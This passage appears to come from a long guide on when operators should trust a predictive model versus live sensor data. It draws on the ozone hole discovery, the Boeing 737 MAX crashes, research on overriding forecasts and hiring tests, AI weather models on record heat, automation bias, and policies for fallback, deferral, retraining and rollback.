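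The method's estimates of what a repair would gain may be more useful. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults in the music service's data, outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a join was failing for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have gained little. A faulty table of payment types was doing more damage. In week 9, the test correctly identified a mix-up of currency units as the most valuable repair. Without step 3, it would have estimated that this repair made the model slightly worse. The method missed a sharp loss of accuracy in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving almost doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

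Leest and colleagues created the faults themselves and assumed that the engineers had identified them correctly. In tests where engineers had found only some of four faults, the estimates improved with each additional fault found. They did not test what happens when engineers blame the wrong fault, which is the hard part in a control room. The method measures the damage from a fault only after somebody has diagnosed it. It also covers only faults in the model's inputs, so it could test the thermometer feed but not the demand meters.

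### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

The story of the ozone hole's discovery is often told as a warning against discarding surprising data. In the Lawrence Hall of Science's version, *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists had told their computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range, so they missed the hole until Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported it in May 1985.

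Bhartia and McPeters, two of the NASA scientists, reject this account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They say the software marked unusual readings as suspect but kept them, and the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the data. McPeters had given more detail in a letter, which Pukelsheim published in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) after trying to trace the story. The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (the usual unit for the amount of ozone overhead) because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. In mid-1984, when the team was processing data from October 1983, the number of flags suddenly rose.

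The team first suspected the ageing satellite but found nothing wrong with it. They then checked its readings against a long-trusted source, a ground station at the South Pole. The station reported a normal 300 units, but its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The station's next good data came in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite's readings. The team submitted a conference abstract in December.

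NASA's scientists checked a second sensor, as a careful operator should, and it misled them. In the control-room table, a second set of meters that shows no gap reduces the probability of a real change from 16% to 2%. An operator who then concludes that nothing has changed is being reasonable, but will be wrong in two cases out of a hundred. A third instrument, at the British station at Halley Bay, had recorded the low values and would have helped. In October 1983 one of the station's scientists wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm them, but the letter went to a NASA centre that did not handle the satellite data, and nobody had processed the relevant readings yet.

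Farman remembered events differently. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), he says the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at the flags. But he also says NASA had not deleted the readings and knew about the low ozone before his paper came out. Farman and NASA therefore agree that the popular version is wrong on its main point. The December abstract supports NASA's claim to have found the low values independently, although it can't show how quickly anyone noticed the flags. Gavin blames poor communication between research groups more than trust in an algorithm.

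The satellite readings also relied on a model. To convert the light it measured into an amount of ozone, NASA's software used 21 standard ozone profiles based on past measurements, with totals from 200 to 650 units. Readings far below 200 were unreliable because they fell outside that range, just as a demand forecast is unreliable at 40 °C if its training data include no days that hot. The team got usable values by extrapolating from the two lowest profiles, and later measurements showed that the resulting maps were roughly right. Deployers should check how much of their "live data" is calculated.

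### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the surprising reading was false and the software acted on it. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. At high angles, a system called MCAS automatically pushes the nose down. (MCAS is a fixed control rule and makes no predictions, but it shows what can happen when software believes a live signal without checking it.)

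In October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. According to Medcom.id, the new sensor read 21° too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. MCAS had used only the faulty sensor, although the aircraft had a second one on the other side of the fuselage. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that official investigators listed this design among nine contributing factors. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Ethiopia's investigators also blamed MCAS and a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, although US accident investigators contested their report.

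Several checks could have exposed the weakness earlier. The Indonesian investigators' *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) found that the engineer who installed the sensor had not recorded the test values. Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a detailed analysis to find single points of failure. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would but never simulated the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the confusing set of alarms that such a reading also causes.

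According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the aircraft's electronics could detect a broken circuit, but a bent or badly calibrated sensor still produced data marked "valid". A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Whenever the pilots corrected MCAS's nose-down movement with the electric switches and let go, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

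The new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight, since the comparison doesn't show which sensor is right. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for normal differences between the sensors, and a 21° error is far above that. If the difference is smaller, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. If one sensor reads a steady 2° while the other jumps between 0° and 5°, the middle value stays at 2°.

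The previous result comes from the same two sensors, so it isn't an independent third vote. If one sensor reads 4° too high, the difference between the two stays below the limit, and when the true angle falls, the middle value can follow the faulty sensor. The redesign also limits MCAS itself, which can now activate only once each time the angle becomes high. Boeing's *737 Updates* states that MCAS will never provide more input than a pilot can counteract with the control column.

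The ozone and MCAS cases differ in how dangerous delay was, and that matters as much as the difference in their sensors. The ozone scientists doubted a true reading and took until October to check their satellite data, but losing those few months put nobody in danger. MCAS acted on a false reading within seconds, and people died. An aircraft needs a safe response before anyone can diagnose the problem, and switching MCAS off was such a response because pilots can fly without it. A grid operator can't simply switch off demand forecasting, and must schedule some generation even while the meters are in doubt.

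### Forged live signals

The calculations so far assume that sensors fail by accident, but someone who breaks into a power grid's monitoring network can also send false readings on purpose, which security researchers call false data injection. An accidental fault usually makes readings inconsistent, so that a total no longer equals the sum of its parts, for example. Tampering with one meter has the same effect, but an attacker who controls enough of the related readings can change them together so that the sums still match. Agreement between sensors is then much weaker evidence that their readings are correct.

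Suppose the operator adds forgery as a possible explanation, with a starting probability of only 0.1%, and assumes that a forger would make both sets of meters show the gap. The probability of forgery rises to 3% after the first gap and to 6% after the second set agrees. Forgery is then about twice as likely as an ordinary meter fault, because the second set's agreement has nearly ruled out an ordinary fault but made forgery more likely. A forger could also send readings that match the prediction, which would hide a real change in demand and leave no gap.

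Defenders can make this harder by authenticating messages from meters and keeping some sensors on a separate network. Authentication shows where a reading came from, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the meter. Frequency is a useful independent check because anyone can measure it at an ordinary socket, without using the company's computer network. The official advice to check an AI system's output against other sensors also works best when a single intruder couldn't reach them all.

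Live data normally deserve more trust than a model in unfamiliar conditions, but only if the operator has reason to believe that they are genuine. If someone may have forged them, the model's prediction is valuable evidence because it rests partly on older data that the forger may not have touched. Frequent retraining can destroy this advantage, just as it can hide an accidental meter fault. If a forger lowers the readings by a further 0.1 GW each day and the deployer retrains the model every night, the gap between the predictions and the readings may still be too small to notice after 24 days, when the readings are 2.4 GW too low. Comparing the readings with predictions from an older version of the model, or with generation records from another network, could still expose the change.

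## Arguments for and against overriding the model

Suppose the operator has checked the meters and concluded that the readings are genuine. The weighted average already lowers the estimate from 40.0 GW to 38.46 GW. An operator who overrides the model goes further, setting aside its figure for this evening and acting on the meters or on judgement.

The argument for keeping to the prediction runs like this:

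1. On average, statistical predictions are at least as accurate as expert judgement.
2. When experts override such predictions case by case, accuracy falls on average.
3. This evening resembles the evenings on which engineers tested the model.

If all of that is true, an operator who feels sure that the model is wrong is probably mistaken. The argument for following the live signal is:

1. The meters measure demand on this very evening, whereas the model infers it from other evenings.
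2. A learned model may run far outside its training data without giving any sign of it.
3. Operators can recognise the evenings on which this happens.

Someone could accept that most overrides do harm and still approve of one made just after an emergency text, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The main disagreement is over whether people can recognize such evenings without mistaking many ordinary evenings for them.

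### Formulas compared with experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate in 1954 with a book comparing clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. By 1996 there were 136 comparisons across many fields. From these, Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's count that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician.

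"Equal or superior" includes ties, so the count measures how rarely experts were more accurate than statistical methods, but not the size of the difference. The difference seems modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods.

So the claim about averages is well supported, but it is narrower than the question the operator faces. Grove and Meehl describe two ways of combining the same data, in the head or by a formula. An operator who weighs temperature, cloud cover, hour and weekday in the head will probably predict less accurately than the model. But the model's inputs don't include the 17:00 meter reading, and a formula can combine that reading with the model's prediction. The research therefore supports 38.46 GW, which comes from such a formula, at least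 as well as it supports 40.0 GW.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

The claim that overrides lower accuracy has less support. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where software produced a sales forecast and planners could change it. In three of the four companies, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

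*Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives a more detailed breakdown for three manufacturers and a retailer. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the software's forecasts, with promotion plans, weather forecasts and stock data available. They changed 19% of the 66,068 forecasts. The table gives the average absolute error of the changed forecasts, excluding the most extreme values, and the median bias.

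| Change | Number | Average error, software | Average error, after change | Bias, software | Bias, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 9.8% too low | 9.4% too high |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 14.0% too high | 2.2% too low |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | none | 39.2% too high |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 22.3% too high | 3.6% too low |

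Upward and downward changes together cut the manufacturers' average error from about 37% to 34% but raised the retailer's from about 36% to 49%. The forecasts that the manufacturers' staff raised were usually too low, but the staff raised them about twice as much as they should have. The retailer's staff raised forecasts that had no bias to correct.

The operator's change is not safe merely because it is downward. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism, which is unsurprising in a meeting with marketing and sales staff who hope to sell more. A grid operator fears a shortage more than waste, and so is tempted to keep a high figure when the evidence supports a low one.

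The size of a change was a better guide to its quality. Among the manufacturers' larger changes, 74% of the increases and 79% of the decreases were in the right direction, compared with 55% and 63% of the smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to planners making large changes when they have firm information and small ones when they have a vague feeling. Staff don't seem to have learned much from their mistakes. After a change in the wrong direction, 33% of the manufacturers' next changes were also wrong, about their usual rate.

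Changing a forecast in the right direction reduces its error as long as the change is less than twice as large as needed. If the operator lowers the forecast from 40.0 to 38.46 GW, the new figure is more accurate whenever demand turns out below 39.23 GW. Lowering it all the way to 37.6 GW helps only if demand is below 38.8 GW. A partial change is therefore safer when the reasons for the change are uncertain.

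At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the staff. For the forecasts that staff raised, this method's average error was 27.6%, against 32.1% for the software and 64.9% for the staff. The staff may have been right to distrust the software, but recent sales data would have been a better replacement for its forecasts than their own estimates.

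Overshooting may come from paying too much attention to the story behind a change. According to *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (2019), forecasters who adjusted for promotions were distracted from the base rate (what usually happens) and misread the information they had.

### Hiring against a test score

Overrides did worse in a study of recruitment. Hoffman, Kahn and Li followed 15 firms in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015). The firms hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against the rating. The median stay in these jobs was only 99 days, so the researchers used length of stay as their main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter.

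The study counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. It divided that count by the maximum possible in the applicant pool, so that managers with few green applicants would not seem to override the model more than they did. The average rate across pools was 22%.

The design rests on a simple model of what managers want. A manager values a candidate at

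(1 − k) · a + k · b

where a is the candidate's worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression, and k is the weight on it. If k is zero, a manager makes an exception only because of good private information, so managers who make more exceptions should end up with better hires. If k is large, they should end up with worse ones.

Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a rate of exceptions one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying in the job for about 6% less time. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

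One objection is that the firms recorded hires but not job offers, so a yellow applicant hired because every green one turned down the job would look like an exception. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. The green applicants among them stayed 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, though that estimate is imprecise. Applicants passed over in favour of a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one.

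Managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so other differences between them could partly explain the result. The result also doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, because some managers may have had valuable information. The researchers warn that judgement may be worth more in skilled work.

The sales planners and the recruiters probably differed most in what they based their changes on. A planner may know that a promotion starts on Monday, which the software does not take into account, while a recruiter usually has an impression from an interview. The recruiters in this study also did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to correct a mistaken belief. A grid operator, by contrast, sees the outcome the same evening. Overrides based on impressions, wishes or small doubts therefore do lower accuracy, but overrides in general did not in three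 of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the clearest kind of exception to following a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should keep the 90% estimate, because the injury is certain, its effect is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for it. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

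An emergency text to millions of phones is a broken leg for a demand model that has no such input. A meter reading that is 2.4 GW below the prediction doesn't qualify, because the reading has its own error and the gap could be due to chance. A feeling that "people seem to be staying in tonight" is even further from qualifying, since the operator doesn't know whether it is true or how much it would change demand.

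Overriding the model is risky because people see exceptions where there are none. Suppose that 20 evenings in 1,000 are true exceptions, and that an override removes 1.8 GW of error on each of them but adds 0.3 GW on each of the other 980. An operator who catches 18 of the 20 exceptions removes 32.4 GW of error in total. If the same operator also overrides on one ordinary evening in ten, the 98 needless overrides add 29.4 GW, which cancels nearly all the benefit. At one in fifty, they would add only about 6 GW. One correct override removes as much error as six needless ones add, so overriding can still reduce total error with some false alarms, but not many.

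This also matters when judging whether the evening resembles those on which engineers tested the model. The model's past accuracy is relevant only if it does. The operator can tell from the temperature that a 40 °C evening is different, but has to learn about an emergency text from another source.

When current conditions no longer resemble the model's training data, the operator's judgement is not necessarily better than the model's. The operator has never seen a 40 °C evening either, and their sense of what is normal comes from much the same past as the training data. The heat therefore weakens the case for the prediction and for a hunch about equally. It does not weaken the case for the meter reading in the same way, because the reading was taken during the heat.

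### AI weather models and record heat

Weather forecasting is a large test of whether learned models fail without warning in conditions unlike their training data. AI models trained on decades of past weather now run alongside older models that solve the equations of physics. This compares two kinds of model rather than a model with live data, but a physics-based model depends much less on having similar weather in its data.

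*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. It counts a heat record whenever the temperature in a grid cell exceeded its highest value for that calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the years on which all the AI models were trained. There were 162,751 such records in 2020.

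Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. But HRES was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models underestimated how hot the hot records would be and how cold the cold ones would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so a control room would gain little from finding that two of them agreed.

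Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that much of this apparently strong support for the claim that learned models fail quietly outside their range comes from comparing two different kinds of forecast. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study learned to minimise squared error, so each estimates the average of all the outcomes that could follow. HRES produces one possible outcome. An average is almost always less extreme than the outcomes that go into it.

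An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose evening temperatures vary around the seasonal norm with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and a physics-based run varies just as much, with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. The forecast with the smallest squared error then shrinks the run's departure from the norm to 0.9 times its size. Over all evenings, this shrunken forecast has a typical error of 1.31 °C, compared with 1.34 °C for the run itself. But on evenings that turn out 10 °C above the norm, the run averages 9.0 °C above it and the shrunken forecast only 8.1 °C. This shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, even though there is nothing wrong with the forecast.

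That reproduces much of what Zhang and colleagues found, though probably not all. They also tested cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the old record. In the invented example, the shrunken forecast would do better on that test, because when it predicts 10 °C above the norm, the outcome averages 10 °C above, but when the run predicts 10 °C above, the outcome averages only 9 °C above. In the real test HRES still did better, which suggests that these AI models have some trouble with unprecedented weather.

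### Forecasts that give a range

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing only ensemble forecasts, each a set of 50 to 64 possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, and this time the AI models did better on record heat as well.

| Record heat in 2022 | Physics-based | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
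|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every outcome in the ensemble | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | – | 21% | 24% |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. The ranges in the first row cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.)

Three days ahead, about 148 records occurred for every 100 that the physics-based ensemble implied, and 97 for every 100 that WeatherNext 2 implied. For example, as 19 July 2022 approached, the physics-based ensemble for London narrowed around temperatures that were too low. The actual temperature was above every outcome in its forecasts from 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI models still gave temperatures near the actual one a substantial probability.

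Some of the physics-based ensemble's errors can be corrected. When the researchers adjusted it using its errors from earlier years, it missed only 9–16% of records entirely, about as few as the AI models. Its Brier score for records improved by 14%, still well short of the AI models' gains.

The result depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, which contained 795,818 records. ERA5, the long-term reconstruction that defined the old records, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Results against ERA5 were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again outperformed the physics-based ensemble, with Brier scores for records 7% to 19% better. The study covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

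For storms, the evidence depends on what is being forecast. In conference slides, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI models predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than HRES, and others in which they predicted the storms' intensity less accurately than physics-based forecasts. AI models also predicted a severe North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. An emergency planner might therefore reasonably use an AI forecast to decide where to evacuate, but be more cautious about using it to decide how strong a shelter has to be.

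The better results may be partly because a local record is often not new to the model. A temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Spain, and a global model was trained on data from both. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because the rain resembled past extremes elsewhere. The control room's model was trained on data from only one country, and its stated error stays at 0.8 GW even at 40 °C. The claim about failing without warning is still sound for a model like that. Wessel and colleagues' results are evidence against extending the claim to every learned model, and against assuming that the older, physics-based method is always safer in extreme conditions.

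### Whether operators recognise exceptions

The sales data contain some evidence that people can tell when a model is doing worse than usual. At the manufacturers, the software's median error was 13.6% on forecasts that staff left alone and about 20% on those they changed. The products whose forecasts they changed were somewhat harder to predict, but that explains only part of the difference, because the software also did worse on them relative to simply repeating the previous month's sales. Its median error was 61% of the error from that method on forecasts staff left alone, and about 80% on those they changed.

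Experiments are less encouraging when the cases differ from the model's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, note that most studies of people working with AI test them on cases drawn at random from the same data as the model's training cases. The AI performs better on such cases than on unfamiliar ones, which leaves people little to add. They therefore included unfamiliar cases as well. For example, a model that predicts reoffending might be trained only on older defendants and then tested on younger ones. Participants saw the AI's prediction and made the final decision. The study used two datasets on reoffending and one of short biographies, from which participants guessed each person's profession.

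On familiar cases, people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and in the reoffending tasks people were occasionally slightly more accurate than the AI. They were also less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants than about familiar ones, so they had some ability to notice its mistakes. But overriding the AI safely requires people to agree with it less often on unfamiliar cases, and in the biography task they agreed with it more often.

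The researchers also let some participants change a case's details and see how the prediction changed. These participants found the AI more useful, but their decisions were no more accurate. They were more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. These results don't show how experienced operators would perform in their own field, but they suggest that an operator needs more than an explanation of the prediction. A separate source of information could help.

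Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system and to overlook or explain away evidence against it. A standard example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 when the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates a position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and current. The officers thought the position on the screen still came from live satellite data, but it was now a prediction. The only signs of the change were a brief alarm and a few small letters on the receiver's display.

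A second navigation receiver on the bridge, which used radio signals from shore, was still working, but nobody compared the two receivers' positions. Near Nantucket, an officer failed to see an expected buoy. He told the captain he had seen it, because the screen showed the ship on course. More than 34 hours after the cable failed, the ship ran aground about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt. American investigators blamed overreliance on the automated system, along with poor training and equipment design.

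The error grew by only about half a mile an hour, so the screen never became obviously wrong. The officers were experienced and the contrary evidence was within reach, but to catch the error they would have needed to compare the two receivers routinely, before they had any reason for suspicion. The claim that operators recognise exceptions is therefore the weakest argument for following the live signal. It is reasonable when something conspicuous points to the exception, such as a public emergency or a temperature outside the training range, but not when the model drifts slowly while everything on the screen looks normal.

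### Overrides in the control room

On a familiar evening, with no known cause for the gap, neither argument justifies dropping the model, because its test results still apply. The operator should use the weighted figure of 38.46 GW and not adjust it by 0.3 GW because of a feeling about the mood of the country. Small changes of this kind often made sales forecasts worse.

On the 40 °C evening, the operator has good reasons to mostly set the model aside, and those reasons don't depend on judging how people will behave. But if the heat has doubled the model's standard error, the weighted estimate is already 37.9 GW, so overriding the model completely would lower it by only 0.3 GW, to 37.6 GW.

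An emergency text justifies an override on a familiar evening too, but the operator still has to decide how much to change the forecast. The sales planners' typical mistake was to change a forecast for a good reason but by too much, so the operator should base the size of the change on past cases where possible. In California, demand fell by about 2.1 GW from a peak of about 51 GW, or 4%. Reducing the 40.0 GW forecast by the same share, 1.6 GW, gives 38.4 GW. This figure is rough because it is based on a single event in another country, so it should carry a wide margin.

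The operator must also avoid counting the text's effect twice. If phones received it at 16:30, the 17:00 readings already include people's response, and subtracting another 1.6 GW from 37.6 GW would give 36.0 GW and risk a shortage. If phones receive it at 17:15, the readings include none of the response and the subtraction is correct. Before adjusting a live signal for a news event, the operator should check whether the event happened before or after the measurement.

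## Rules for falling back, alerting, retraining and rolling back

An override changes the forecast for a single evening. A deployer also needs standing rules for when to temporarily stop relying on the model, call an engineer, train a new version or return to an old one. The operator may have only minutes to decide on a fallback, whereas the deployer may have to wait weeks for enough outcomes to retrain the model.

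### The cost threshold for falling back

Let p be the probability that the model is invalid, meaning that shift has made its predictions too unreliable to use. Let C be the cost of a needless fallback, and L the extra loss from trusting an invalid model instead of falling back. Falling back is a mistake only if the model is valid, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C. Trusting the model is a mistake only if it is invalid, so its expected cost is p · L. Falling back is cheaper when

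p · L > (1 − p) · C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the control room's fallback is to schedule generation with a simple rule based on recent demand and to keep extra power stations ready. If C is $50,000 and L is $950,000, the threshold is 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 5%.

After the first gap of −2.4 GW, the probability of shift was 16%, so the operator should fall back even though chance, at 51%, is still the most likely explanation. In 1,000 such comparisons, about 31 would show a gap that large, and shift would cause only five of them. Falling back every time would waste about 26 × $50,000 = $1.3 million and save 5 × $950,000 = $4.75 million. Five out of six fallbacks would be needless, which could tempt operators to ignore the rule. A second set of meters would help. If it shows no gap, the probability of shift drops to 2% and the operator can keep using the model.

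Setting the threshold doesn't require precise costs. At a 16% probability of shift, falling back is worthwhile as long as L is more than about $260,000. The quality of the fallback matters more. The figures above are for a fallback that always costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of damage when the model is invalid. If it prevented only half the damage, L would be $450,000 and the threshold 10%. The fallback also shouldn't rely entirely on the meters, since there is a 32% chance they are faulty.

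### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is a way of designing a control system so that it stays safe even if its most capable part fails. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, called Simplex, in the 1990s. For example, suppose an AI controller decides how much load to put on a transformer whose temperature must never exceed 110 °C. The design would have these parts:

1. A monitor reads the transformer's temperature every minute.
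2. A backup controller reduces the load by a simple rule. Engineers have verified that the temperature rises by at most 4 °C after the backup takes over.
3. A switching rule hands control to the backup while there is still time. If the temperature can rise by 2 °C between readings and the thermometer can be wrong by 1 °C, the switch has to happen at 110 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 103 °C.
4. A stricter rule governs the return to the AI controller, for example that the temperature must stay below 95 °C for half an hour. If the AI controller could take over again at 102 °C, control might pass back and forth every few minutes.

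The guarantee depends only on the other parts and on the limits of 4, 2 and 1 °C, so nobody has to estimate the probability that the AI controller has failed or understand why.

Many AI uses lack the timely measurements or the verified backup that this design needs. A bank that approves loans with a model has no equivalent of the thermometer, because defaults happen months later. It also has no verified backup, because refusing every loan would ruin the bank and nobody has proved a limit on the mistakes that human loan officers make. A demand forecast has no verified backup either, although the grid has some protection of this kind. If frequency falls too far, relays automatically disconnect some customers to prevent a wider blackout, but no company would want to depend on that every time a forecast fails.

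The stricter condition for switching back is useful even without a guarantee. During a fallback, the control room can keep running the model in the background and compare its predictions with outcomes. A valid model's error is within 1 GW on 79% of evenings, but a model that predicts 2.4 GW too much is that accurate on only 4%. One evening with an error under 1 GW therefore reduces the probability of shift from 16% to about 1%. But if the fallback began at 40 °C, an accurate prediction on a 25 °C evening is little evidence that the model will be accurate in the next heatwave. The deployer could resume using the model only on evenings no hotter than 36 °C, the highest temperature in its training data.

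### Abstention and deferral

A fallback can also apply to individual cases. In abstention, the model gives no answer when a case is unfamiliar or the model's confidence is low. In deferral, software sends the case to a person. Both methods suit the national demand forecast poorly, because each half-hour has only one forecast and it cannot be skipped. They work better for the transformer-fault model, since engineers can inspect a few doubtful transformers while the model handles the rest.

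*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) studies deferral when the task is to choose an action, such as the interest rate on a small loan. Past records show the profit only at the rate the lender offered. Its method trains the AI together with a router that sends each case to the AI or a person, whichever is predicted to do better, so the AI can specialise in cases that people find hard. The router can also choose among several people with different strengths. In tests with real and simulated human decisions, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

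The router learns from past cases, so it can't reliably predict whether a person or the AI will do better on a case unlike any of them. Gao and colleagues therefore add a detector, trained only on familiar cases, and send some of the cases it flags as unfamiliar to people. They assume that people "might generalize better", and cite evidence that people outperformed an algorithm at pricing unusual orders. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, however, people were only occasionally more accurate than the AI on unfamiliar cases.

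Deferring to a person saves money only if the person prevents enough mistakes to cover the cost of the review. If a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $1,000, the person has to be at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. If the model is wrong on 30% of unfamiliar cases and the person on 28%, each review costs $50 and saves an average of $20. The deployer can measure the difference in accuracy by having both the model and a person judge a random sample of unfamiliar cases, then comparing their judgments with the outcomes once those are known.

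Distribution shift also increases the number of deferrals just when people are busiest. Suppose the fault model checks 200 transformers a day and normally defers 5% of them, or 10, to an engineer who can inspect 20. In a heatwave it defers 30%, or 60. The backlog grows by 40 a day, so after five days it reaches 200 and the newest case will wait ten days. If the engineer rushes, accuracy may fall to no better than the model's. The deployer needs a rule for waiting cases, such as reducing the load on those transformers, and should have the engineer first inspect those where a failure would do the most harm.

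### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest retraining policy is a fixed schedule. Suppose retraining costs $2,000, and each day since the last retraining adds $10 to the daily cost of forecast errors. With T days between retrainings, retraining and the added errors together cost an average of 2,000 / T + 10 · T / 2 dollars a day. This is lowest at T = √(2 × 2,000 / 10) = 20 days, when each averages $100 a day.

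The calculation assumes that the model gets worse steadily. If nothing changes, the schedule wastes money, and if people's habits change overnight, the model may stay wrong for nearly three weeks. Retraining after each drift alarm avoids both problems in principle. But an alarm can be false, come before there are enough new outcomes to learn from, or result from corrupted data. The new model can also be worse than the old one.

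### How Retrain-Alert-Rollback works

Sadeghian and colleagues designed Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR) to deal with these problems. The system is always in one of five states: normal service, a limited trial of a new model, a full trial, a soft hold or a hard hold. It measures time in records, one for each prediction. To start retraining, it must be in normal service and pass three gates:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm and estimated when the change began.
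2. Outcomes are available for at least 70% of a training window of 2,700 records that starts at the estimated change. All the training data then come from after the change, if the estimate is right. If outcomes arrive 800 records late, this takes about 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 records.
3. The current model has become clearly less accurate, by 5 percentage points in the main tests. The comparison leaves out the last 200 records before the estimated change, because detectors often date a change too late.

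If there is a drift alarm but the second or third gate fails, RAR alerts a person, keeps the current model in service and monitors it more closely. RAR can still retrain the model later if the missing outcomes arrive while the alarm is active. It also alerts someone if there is no drift alarm but accuracy falls or the data look suspicious.

A new model first handles 20% of cases until 300 of their outcomes are known. It then handles all cases for another 600 outcomes, while the old model continues to make predictions in the background. Software engineers call this kind of trial a canary deployment. RAR returns to the old model if any of the following happens:

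- The new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin.
- The new model is less accurate than always guessing the most common answer.
- The incoming data appear corrupted for a sustained period.
- The outcomes needed to judge the trial do not arrive in time.

Before rolling back, RAR checks that the new model gives the same answer to every case while the old model's answers still vary. Disagreement between the two models is not enough, because a correct new model will disagree with the old one on almost every case if the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed.

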